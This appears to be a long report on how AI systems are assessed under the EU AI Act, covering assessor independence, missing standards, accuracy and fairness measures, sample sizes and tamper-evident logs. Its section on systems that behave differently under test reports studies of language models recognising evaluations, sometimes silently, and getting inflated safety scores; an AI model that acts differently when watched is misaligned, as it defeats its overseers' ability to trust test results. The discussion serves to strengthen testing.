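*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine why companies might document their systems well but do little to prevent harm. In the model, a vendor meets the visible requirements for selling its product, then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. Penalties depend on someone finding evidence, and customers who can't easily switch vendors have less reason to look for it.

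In the model's example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when switching is hard and there are no independent audits, and to 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audit rights brings it to zero, and by the model's formula these rights would be enough even if switching remained hard. The model assumes that the audits produce real evidence. It supports giving outsiders a right to investigate, but can't show which way of paying them works best.

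| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The provider no longer pays its assessor directly | The provider can still shop around if it chooses the assessor |
| Assignment by a regulator | The provider can't choose a lenient assessor | Hard to do with few qualified assessors; the regulator may have its own interests |
| Rotation | No assessor can keep a client indefinitely | Assessors still want new clients, and each new one has to learn the system |
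| Repeat checks | A false result can come to light | They need the same version and a measurable result |
| Published reports | Outsiders can compare systems and assessors | Companies may withhold bad results |

Rotating assessors has the weakest support. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reporting was still widespread. An assessor that has to give up one client still benefits from a reputation for leniency when seeking the next. For AI systems, rotation would also lose the assessor's knowledge of how a system has changed over dozens of updates.

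Pooled fees and assigned assessors work better together. If the stadium company paid into a fund but could pick its assessor, assessors would still compete to please it. If a regulator assigned the assessor but let the company and assessor negotiate the fee, the company might offer more for a favourable report. The fee also has to cover proper tests, or the assessor will be tempted to skip them.

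Assigning assessors to providers would require a change in the law, because Article 43 lets the provider choose. It would also be difficult at first, with only two qualified bodies. A random draw would still stop the provider from choosing the more lenient one, but if one had a conflict of interest, only the other could be assigned.

Random repeat checks are less likely to deter cheating when an assessor handles few cases. If an authority repeats a random 20% of assessments, an assessor that falsifies five has a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8⁵), but one that falsifies a single assessment has only a 20% chance. As long as notified bodies handle only a few AI systems a year, authorities should repeat a larger share, perhaps all of the error-rate tests for biometric systems.

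Published reports would help most if companies couldn't choose which results to publish. Notified bodies must already tell their notifying authority about the certificates they issue, refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw. The authority could publish the totals for each body without revealing trade secrets. A low refusal rate would help the authority decide whose tests to repeat first, though it might only mean that the body's clients were well prepared.

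## What must a system meet to pass?

Even a fully independent assessor needs criteria to judge a system against, and the AI Act sets very few numerical ones. Most of its requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently".

| Article | Subject | Requirement | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Remaining risks must be acceptable, and tests must use measures and limits defined beforehand | None |
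| 10 | Data | Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | None |
| 11 | Technical documentation | The file must show that the system complies, and the provider must keep it up to date | None |
| 12 | Logs | The system must record events automatically, to a degree that suits its purpose | None |
| 13 | Transparency | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it properly | None |
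| 14 | Human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | Two people must confirm each remote biometric identification |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | The system must reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it | None |

Article 14 contains the only figure that works as a pass mark, and it applies to the stewards rather than the software. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before the club may act on it. This rule reduces the number of innocent visitors turned away but lets in more banned ones. In the earlier example, the software recognised 97% of banned visitors and raised 40 false alarms per game, and stewards misjudged one alert in ten. With two stewards judging independently instead of one, the club would turn away 0.4 innocent visitors per game (40 × 0.1²) instead of four, but it would stop only 79% of banned visitors (0.97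 × 0.9²) instead of 87%.

### From "appropriate" to a pass mark

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's request for standards explains that accuracy here means the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. In machine learning, the word usually means the share of all predictions that are correct. A provider that reports only that share may therefore not have shown that its system meets the legal requirement.

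A harmonised standard is supposed to make the phrase more precise. The draft on accuracy and robustness is meant to cover how to select, measure and validate performance measures, and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect that it will not set acceptable error rates, because standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and experts have not agreed on acceptable rates for so many different uses.

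This lets the provider choose the number. The provider must define its limits before testing, justify its choice of measures in the technical documentation, and declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The stadium company might promise at most one false alarm per thousand visitors and at most 5% missed matches.

The notified body then has to decide whether those limits are strict enough, which takes judgement, and whether the system meets them, which is mostly a matter of measurement. A company could pass by setting itself an easy limit. For the hiring tool, the provider makes both decisions itself.

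### The European standards in late 2026

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has been working on AI standards since June 2021. Nannini and colleagues list the main standards for the AI Act. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
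| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets (Article 10) | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias (Article 10) | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logs, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12–14) | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Sent for public enquiry in May 2026 |

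EN 18286 is the first standard published to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and it applies to providers in every sector. But it covers Article 17, which is not one of the seven articles on the system itself, so none of those seven yet has a standard that gives a presumption of conformity.

Publication alone has no legal effect. The European Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act, then has it cited in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. This took about three months for EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. *prEN 18282*, a page in the online catalogue iTeh Standards, listed 12 January 2027 as the cybersecurity standard's publication date. At the same pace, the Commission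 would cite it in April 2027, eight months before the rules for listed uses start.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission originally set a tight timetable for the standards. It requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. In 2025 it replaced the request to match the final law and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. Only the quality management standard was ready by then.

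JTC 21 could not adopt an existing international standard either. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act approach risk. The standard is largely about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about harm to other people.

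The Commission also had a dozen officials review all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope, and how the standards fit together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional measure, which lets them publish a draft standard without the usual formal vote if it gets a positive result in the public enquiry. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts. Comments from the enquiry will have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so a reviewer could spot a weak bias test and still see it published. The Commission can still refuse to cite such a standard, but it would then have to explain a further delay to companies that are already waiting.

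### Assessing a system without standards

If the standards come late, the stadium company needs a notified body, which must work directly from the Act. EU product law is meant to allow this, since legal requirements should be precise enough for authorities and providers to judge compliance without a standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that "appropriate" accuracy is precise enough.

The assessor has some guidance. The Act's preamble ties accuracy to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and NIST's video tests give a rough idea of that for face recognition. The best algorithm missed 3% of the people on its list in the arena videos, so a company whose software missed 20% on similar footage would need to justify the difference. International documents such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 describe how to measure a classifier's performance. None of this creates a presumption of conformity,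 and two notified bodies could reasonably demand different limits for the same software. They should agree on common limits through the coordination group the Act provides for.

Article 41 lets the Commission write the missing rules itself, as common specifications, when standards are late, don't meet the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. It can do this only if no suitable standard has been cited or is expected within a reasonable time. Providers that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity, while others must show that their own solution is at least as good.

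In February 2026, the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance and said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. This is understandable, because common specifications could lead experts to abandon the unfinished drafts, and the Commission would face the same hard questions about acceptable error rates. But unlike common specifications, guidance gives no presumption of conformity and would not release the stadium company from outside assessment.

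### Choosing a measure for the hiring tool

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and where to set the limit. Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. One such app was advertised as 99.8% accurate. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always returned "no melanoma" could score about as well on the general population while missing every case.

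The hiring tool has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a panel of experts judges 100 of them suitable. The provider compares two versions of its tool with a program that rejects everyone.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Reject everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 60 | 85 | 0 |
| Accuracy: correct decisions out of all decisions | 92% | 87% | 90% |
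| Precision: suitable people among those shortlisted | 60% | 42.5% | Undefined |
| Recall: suitable people whom the tool finds | 60% | 85% | 0% |

Rejecting everyone would be more accurate than using version B. Version A has higher precision, so a recruiter with little time to read applications might choose it. Suitable applicants would prefer B, which overlooks 15 of them, compared with 40 for A. Further testing won't settle which version is better, because that depends on whether the recruiter's time or the applicants' chances matter more.

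Combining the measures hides the disagreement without resolving it. A common choice is the F-score, where P is precision, R is recall, and β sets how much weight recall gets:

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

With β = 1, version A scores higher, at 0.60 to B's 0.57. With β = 2, which gives recall more weight, B scores higher, at 0.71 to A's 0.60. A provider could report either score truthfully. The effect of β is also not proportional, so an outsider can't easily work out from the score how serious the provider considered a missed applicant to be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting each measure separately and documenting the reasons for any weighting. The Act requires separate accuracy figures for the groups a system is meant to be used on, but it does not explicitly require separate figures for each kind of error.

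### Choosing the data and the limit

The test data have to resemble the applications the tool will process after sale. Providers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the training and test data. This becomes harder as the number of groups grows. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and ten kinds of job make 600 combinations, so 6,000 test applications would average only ten per combination. A provider might match only the overall shares of women and of people over 50, and end up with hardly any women over 50.

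Repeat applicants create the same problem as faces that appear in both the training and the test photographs. If someone has applied for five jobs, all five applications should go into the same set. But keeping each person's records together makes it harder to balance the data in other ways, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out for patients with several photographs.

The tool's cut-off is the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The acceptance limit is the performance the tool needs before the provider may sell it, such as finding at least 80% of suitable applicants. The provider can lower the cut-off to meet that limit, but this makes the shortlist longer.

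Comparing the tool with human recruiters seems a natural way to set the limit. If recruiters reading the same applications find 70% of the suitable people on average, and that is the limit, version B passes and A fails. If the limit is set by the best recruiter, who might find 90%, both fail. An employer that uses the tool to decide which applications to read first can tolerate more mistakes than one that rejects people without reading their applications. There is also a case for holding software to a higher standard than people, since its decisions may be harder to contest. How to allow for measurement uncertainty is a separate question about the strength of the evidence.

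### One hiring tool, two verdicts

The choice of measure matters most when a provider checks for discrimination. In the next example, 100 women and 100 men apply. The women are better qualified on average, and the tool shortlists equal numbers of women and men.

| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Shortlisted | 35 | 35 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 19 of 50 (38%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
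| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 4 of 50 (8%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |

The tool scores a perfect 1.0 on the impact ratio, which auditors in New York have to report, but it rejects suitable women almost twice as often as suitable men. An assessor who compares selection rates would pass it, and one who compares error rates would probably fail it.

The provider could equalize the error rates by shortlisting 50 women, 40 of them suitable. Both groups would then have 20% of their suitable applicants rejected and 20% of their unsuitable applicants shortlisted. But the selection rate would be 35% for men and 50% for women, an impact ratio of 0.70, which is below the four-fifths guideline.

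Better programming cannot remove this conflict. If b is the share of a group that is suitable, t the share of suitable people whom the tool shortlists, and f the share of unsuitable people whom it shortlists, the group's selection rate is:

b · t + (1 − b) · f

When t and f are the same for both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by (b₁ − b₂)(t − f). Here that is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if t equals f, which would make the tool no better than selecting at random.

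A big practical advantage of selection rates is that an auditor can calculate them without knowing who was suitable. If recruiters who undervalue women judged suitability, the figure of 50 suitable women is too low. A provider should report both measures and explain where its judgements of suitability come from. The Act doesn't name a fairness measure, so a provider can choose the one its tool passes.

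### Why rights are harder than safety

A lift standard can specify how much weight the ropes must hold, and an inspector can hang that weight on them. Engineers still have to decide how rare a failure should be, so product safety also involves value judgements. But nearly everyone agrees that a falling lift is a failure, and the same test works in every building.

People disagree about what counts as failure in a hiring tool, and the law does not set a fixed ratio between groups' selection rates. Under EU equality law, an employer can sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages one group if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary, which courts assess case by case. The same difference in selection rates could be lawful for a job that requires heavy lifting and unlawful for a desk job, so no single limit in a standard would fit both.

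Harms to rights are also hard to add up. A developer can tell the software to treat one kind of error as ten times as bad as another, but this assumes that both belong on the same scale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out how controversial it is to weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Likewise, a low average error rate does not compensate an applicant who was rejected because of her ethnicity.

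A standard could still require providers to report selection and error rates for each group, state their limits in advance and explain large differences. Assessors could check compliance with this disclosure rule, leaving authorities and courts to decide what is lawful.

### Should private bodies write these rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 about the role of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, so the public should know who writes them. On this view, a committee that defines acceptable bias is making law. JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or its experts' affiliations, and the group says a few large companies dominate its work.

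The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting, reviews each finished standard and decides whether to cite it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and member states and the European Parliament can object after a standard is cited. The Commission also considers industry's expertise necessary. Consumer, trade union, small business and environmental groups take part with EU funding, and the small business group leads the working group for the quality management standard. The consumer group, ANEC, has contributed to that standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

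The Commission also cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is limited because the Commission has no official statistics on the experts' employers, an "independent" may have industry clients, and a headcount doesn't show who has the time to write the drafts.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

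That seems fair, although the Commission's review is limited. It checks a standard against the Act, and many different limits would fit the Act's word "appropriate". The Commission also says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard fulfils the legal objectives. The objection would be strongest against a standard that fixed an acceptable level of bias, and publishing the minutes would help in that case. If the standard leaves the level open, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, each provider decides, which is even less public. Publishing providers' limits and reasons would help with that.

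### Who sets the pass mark in a toolkit?

Free toolkits usually don't set a pass mark, so companies have to choose their own, as users of Singapore's and Japan's tools do. But when a toolkit suggests a measure, many users will probably treat it as official, so a badly chosen measure can spread quickly.

The World Privacy Forum, a research organisation, raised this concern in its 2023 review *Risky Analysis*, the source of the 38% figure that the UK government cites. The review covered 18 tools from governments and international bodies, including guidance documents and questionnaires as well as software. The 38% corresponds to seven tools that mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that the Forum considered faulty or unsuitable in that setting.

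One of these was the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law. The Forum objected when tools applied it outside that setting. The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. A developer can build a discriminatory model for which both methods produce harmless-looking explanations.

The 38% is therefore a share of published tools and doesn't measure how often their use harmed anyone. With 18 tools, counting one more or one fewer would change the figure by almost six percentage points. The review came out before Project Moonshot, the Starter Kit and the UK's toolkit, so it can't be used to judge them. Its criticism of particular methods is more useful than the percentage. AI Verify still offers Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, and the hiring example shows how little can be concluded from a perfect impact ratio.

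## How strong is the evidence in a test report or certificate?

Suppose a salesperson tells an employer that a hiring tool passed a test of 100 applications without a single failure. This could be good evidence or almost worthless. Seven questions help to tell which, and they apply to a provider's own report, a government test or a certificate:

1. Did the tester examine the system that is on sale?
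2. Does the measure match the system's use?
3. Is the sample large enough?
4. Could the developer have tuned the system to the test, or repeated the test until it passed?
5. Can someone else repeat the test?
6. Could someone have altered the records?
7. What did the tester leave out?

Testers don't yet agree on how to answer these questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

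### Was it the system on sale?

A report should identify the tested version precisely enough for customers to compare it with their own. For software that a customer installs, a cryptographic fingerprint does this well. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the football club calculates the fingerprint of its face-matching software and it matches the one in the report, the club has the same file that the tester examined.

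The same file can still behave differently with other settings, such as a lower match threshold. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to record the running configuration, including which rules and safeguards the system has loaded. A software package can load only some of its rules while keeping the same name and version number.

A hiring tool that sends job applications to another company's language model has no model file to fingerprint, so its provider has to rely on the supplier's version name to identify the model. The tester should also test the whole tool. The AI Verify Foundation made this a ground rule in Singapore's assurance pilot because a tool built on a model adds data sources and processes that can fail even when the model works. A supplier's excellent scores for its model are therefore weak evidence about the hiring tool.

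### Does the measure match the use?

Suppose the stadium company reports that its software wrongly matches only one pair of photographs in a million. The club's list contains 500 banned people, so the software makes 500 comparisons for every visitor. An innocent visitor has about a 0.05% chance of setting off an alarm, and a crowd of 40,000 would produce about 20 false alarms. The company's figure is correct, but it is the error rate for a single comparison, and the club needs to know how many false alarms to expect from a whole crowd.

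The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), from a group of public bodies in nine countries and the EU, advises testers to define what they want to measure before choosing a test. They should then explain why the test measures it, and keep the test conditions close to those of actual use. It also warns that automatic grading can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score and, like IMDA, recommends having people check a sample of the grades. The guidance is for tests of language models, but it suits the stadium system just as well.

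A test score can describe accuracy on the test questions alone or estimate accuracy on similar questions that nobody tested. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". A customer nearly always wants the second, which is less certain because a different set of questions might have given a different score. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the paper, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the models' ranking might change with a different set of questions.

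### Is the sample large enough?

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
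| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system with a true failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 trials without a failure at most about 5% of the time. The 1% is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero after such a result.

The salesperson's 100 applications are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. To support its promise of at most one false alarm per thousand visitors, the stadium company would need to test about 3,000 innocent volunteers without a false alarm. A test that produces failures has to be larger. To keep the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%, a tester needs 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three.

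A test with many volunteers may still include few from a particular group. If 50 of 300 volunteers are over 70 and the software makes no mistakes, the bound for everyone is 1%, but the bound for people over 70 is almost 6%. Making a separate claim about each of many groups takes even more volunteers. With ten groups and a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To be 95% sure of all ten, the company could use a 99.5% bound for each group, which is about 5.3/n. A bound of 1% would then take about 530 volunteers per group, or 5,300 in total.

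Larger tests also make a good product less likely to fail by chance. Suppose the stadium system's true false alarm rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the promised rate. It would still have a 45% chance of failing a test with 3,000 volunteers, because a single false alarm is enough to fail. With 10,000 volunteers, the company could allow up to four false alarms and still have an upper bound below 0.1%. The same system would then pass about 95% of the time.

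### Why similar trials count for less

These calculations assume that the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Suppose the stadium company gets its 300 trials by sending 30 volunteers through the gate ten times each. If a volunteer looks like someone on the banned list, the software may flag him every time. If he doesn't, his nine later passes add little to what the first one showed.

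The formula given earlier for auditors with shared weaknesses also works for trials. If n trials fall into groups of m, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, then:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, the 300 trials provide as much information as about 55 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 5.5%. With r = 1, they provide only as much as 30, and the bound is about 10%. A report should therefore state both how many different people took part and how many times they walked through the gate.

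The same applies to prompts that a tester creates by rewording a few originals. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 test prompts in 136 families of four close variants. For the 12 best models, the correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20. By the formula, the 544 prompts provide about as much information as 340 to 430 unrelated ones. The paper allows for this by calculating its margins of error from whole families. A company that reworded one CV 300 times would have a much bigger problem, because all 300 trials would belong to one family.

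### Measurement uncertainty

Any measured score could have been somewhat higher or lower with a different sample. Suppose the hiring tool's provider promises to find at least 80% of suitable applicants, and in a test the tool finds 85 out of 100. If q is the measured share, an approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

This gives a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with a true share anywhere from 78% to 92%. The tool scored above the limit, but its true share might be below it.

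Whether a tool passes depends on who bears the risk of a mistake. If every tool that scores at least 80% passes, one that really finds only 78% of suitable applicants would pass more than a third of the time. If the whole margin of error must lie above 80%, a tool that really finds 85% would fail about two times in three. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to document the rule they use to declare a pass or fail. The stricter rule makes sense for a system that can harm people who never agreed to the risk, but the provider then needs a larger test. With 400 suitable applicants, the margin shrinks to 3.5 points and a score of 85% would pass. Finding 400 suitable applicants takes about 4,000 applications if one in ten is suitable.

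The formula accounts only for chance in which test questions were drawn. If a language model grades the answers and misses a fifth of the failures, a measured failure rate of 2% corresponds to a true rate of 2.5%, and a larger test would repeat the same error. Kelly and colleagues used one of Google's models as a grader, then had a competitor's model check the answers it had marked wrong. According to this check, only about 3% of those answers might have been acceptable. This suggests that the grader rarely failed acceptable answers, but the check couldn't reveal wrong answers that the grader had marked as correct.

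### Repeating a test until it passes

Suppose the hiring tool mishandles 2% of applications. It has a 13% chance of getting through 100 applications without a failure (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the provider can try ten times, with 100 new applications each time, the chance that at least one attempt is free of failures is:

1 − (1 − 0.133)¹⁰ = 76%

The provider could then truthfully report a test of 100 applications without a failure. The tool would be no better than before, and a customer who saw only the successful attempt could not know about the other nine.

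One remedy is for the provider to register a test plan with an outsider before testing. The plan fixes the version, data, sample size, measure, pass mark, number of attempts and reasons for excluding a trial. If it allows only one attempt, the tool's chance of passing drops back to 13%. The register has to be public and show which plans never led to a result, or the provider could register ten plans and publish the result of only one.

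Anyone with complete logs of all ten attempts could also estimate the tool's failure rate correctly, because it would have mishandled about 20 of 1,000 applications, or about 2%. The International Network similarly wants testers who refine a test over several rounds to document what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results.

A tester who knows how many attempts the provider gets can also set a harder test. For example, the tester may want a tool with a 2% failure rate to have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the provider gets one attempt, the test must require 149 applications in a row without a failure. If the provider gets ten attempts, the test must require 262 in a row on each attempt.

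None of this stops a provider from tuning its tool to the test data. Suppose a company builds ten versions that are each really 90% accurate and tests them on 100 items. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 95%, and the company will choose that version. It needs new data to discover that this version is no better than the rest. The best protection is to keep the test data private and limit how many times a provider can enter. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private for this reason.

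### Does the system give the right answer every time?

An average score doesn't show whether a system is consistent. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and ran each prompt six times on 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. But Kelly and colleagues estimated that these five would answer all four variants of a task correctly four times each for only 86% of tasks on average.

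Consistency would be even worse if errors were spread at random. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 tries right on about 70% of tasks (0.978¹⁶), but it did so on 92% because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

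Two hiring tools can both score 98% on a test but make errors that affect job applicants differently. One misreads the same 2% of CVs every time, so it might reject everyone who used a particular layout, however often they applied. The other makes random mistakes in 2% of cases, and might reject a person one day and shortlist her the next. A tester can tell the tools apart by submitting each CV several times, and then again with harmless changes such as a different font or order of sections.

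Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so their percentages don't predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use. But the results give buyers a good reason to ask for both single-try and consistency scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores might have considered the two models nearly equal.

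### Systems that behave differently under test

A test is also poor evidence if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Ordinary software can do this if a developer programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that reduced their emissions during official tests. Language models may do it without being programmed to, because they can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

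In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models would consider the question without being asked, or whether they would act on the answer.

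The evidence on whether models change their behaviour when they are being tested is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. In other experiments, researchers altered a model's internal representation of being under test, and its behaviour changed. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that such effects vary in size and direction between models. In some experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers little. It is therefore reasonable to treat changed behaviour as a real risk for tools based on language models, but not to assume that it explains every good result.

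Checking a model's answers for remarks about being tested is not enough to rule out that it noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internals are open to researchers. In all six, the internal representations of tests differed from those of real conversations, yet at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that the model had noticed a test. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

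Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a tool for this purpose that simulates realistic conditions of use. The hiring tool's provider could take a simpler approach and, with permission, resubmit real past applications through the same channel and in the same format as new ones, so that the model had few clues that it was being tested. The stadium system's face-matching model presumably can't reason about whether it is under test, so the main concern there is a deliberate trick by its developers.

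### Can someone else repeat the test?

An outsider can repeat a test with the same data or with new data. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, a repeat on the same photographs should produce exactly the same number of false alarms, and any difference points to a mistake, an altered record or a different version of the software. New photographs show whether the result holds for other people, but the number of false alarms will also vary by chance.

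Two laboratories can test the same system properly and still report false alarm rates that differ threefold by chance. Suppose one reports two false alarms among 3,000 visitors and the other reports six among 3,000 others. If both tested the same system properly and got eight false alarms in total, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. An authority that punished the first laboratory on this evidence would often punish an honest one. It should first ask both laboratories to test the system on the same photographs.

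Others can repeat a test only if the report gives the version, settings, data, grading method and number of runs. Personal data and trade secrets may prevent publication, but the provider can still let a notified body or another laboratory repeat the test in private. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the provider should do this before the supplier withdraws the version.

### Could someone have altered the records?

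A log of all ten attempts is of little use if the provider can delete nine of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 according to who could change them without anyone noticing.

| Grade | Type of record | Undetected changes that are still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | The system, its operator or its provider could change it |
| 1 | Logs that the provider or operator controls | The operator or provider could rewrite them |
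| 2 | Signed records whose fingerprints an outside witness holds | The provider could invent a record before depositing its fingerprint |
| 3 | Records from protected hardware that also proves which software produced them | Someone who broke the hardware's protection could forge them |

Grade 2 is fairly easy to achieve. After each test run, the provider's computer would calculate a fingerprint of the log and send it to an outside organisation, the witness. The witness would not learn what the log contained, which protects trade secrets and personal data. If the provider later edited the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. If the provider numbered its runs and sent a fingerprint for each, a missing run would also be obvious. The provider could still test the system on another computer without recording anything, so the witness can't guarantee that every run was recorded.

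The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not require the logs to be protected against tampering. Logs that satisfy the Act may therefore reach only grade 1. They suggest grade 2 as a provisional minimum for high-risk systems until someone measures how much protection each grade gives in practice.

### What did the tester leave out?

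An unaltered record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded fingerprints of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. Its software stopped reading after 8,388,608 bytes, and it read exactly that many from 74 of the addresses, so those records probably covered only the beginning of a longer file. Signing them would have proved that nobody had changed them, but would not have recovered the missing content.

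For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the tester excluded and why. They keep this statement separate from the grade because better protection against tampering doesn't make a record more complete. A record without this statement supports conclusions only about what the tester observed.

Excluding people from a test can easily change the verdict. Suppose the stadium company promises to miss at most 5% of banned visitors and sends 1,000 volunteers from a test list through the gate. It excludes 50 because their images are too dark or blurred. The software misses 29 of the remaining 950, or 3.1%, and the system passes. But the software will also have to identify banned visitors in poor light on match day, so the 50 should count. If it missed 30 of them, the real figure is 59 out of 1,000,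 or 5.9%, and the system should have failed.

How a tester scores failures to answer can also change the result. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, reasoning that no model should refuse such simple, harmless tasks. Counting refusals as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Either choice can be defensible, but readers need to know which one the tester made.

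### Structured safety arguments

The answers to the seven questions still have to support a conclusion. In a structured safety argument, often called a safety case, the developer states a claim about a system in a particular setting, divides it into smaller claims, and links each to evidence. For the stadium system, the main claim might be that it flags at most one innocent visitor in a thousand at a particular club.

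| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The club uses the tested version | Matching fingerprints and settings | An update after the test |
| The test resembled a match day | Trials at the club's own gates | Worse weather or a denser crowd |
| The false alarm rate is at most 0.1% | No false alarms among 3,000 different volunteers | Too few people from some groups |
| The results are complete | Registered plan and witnessed logs | Test runs on another computer |
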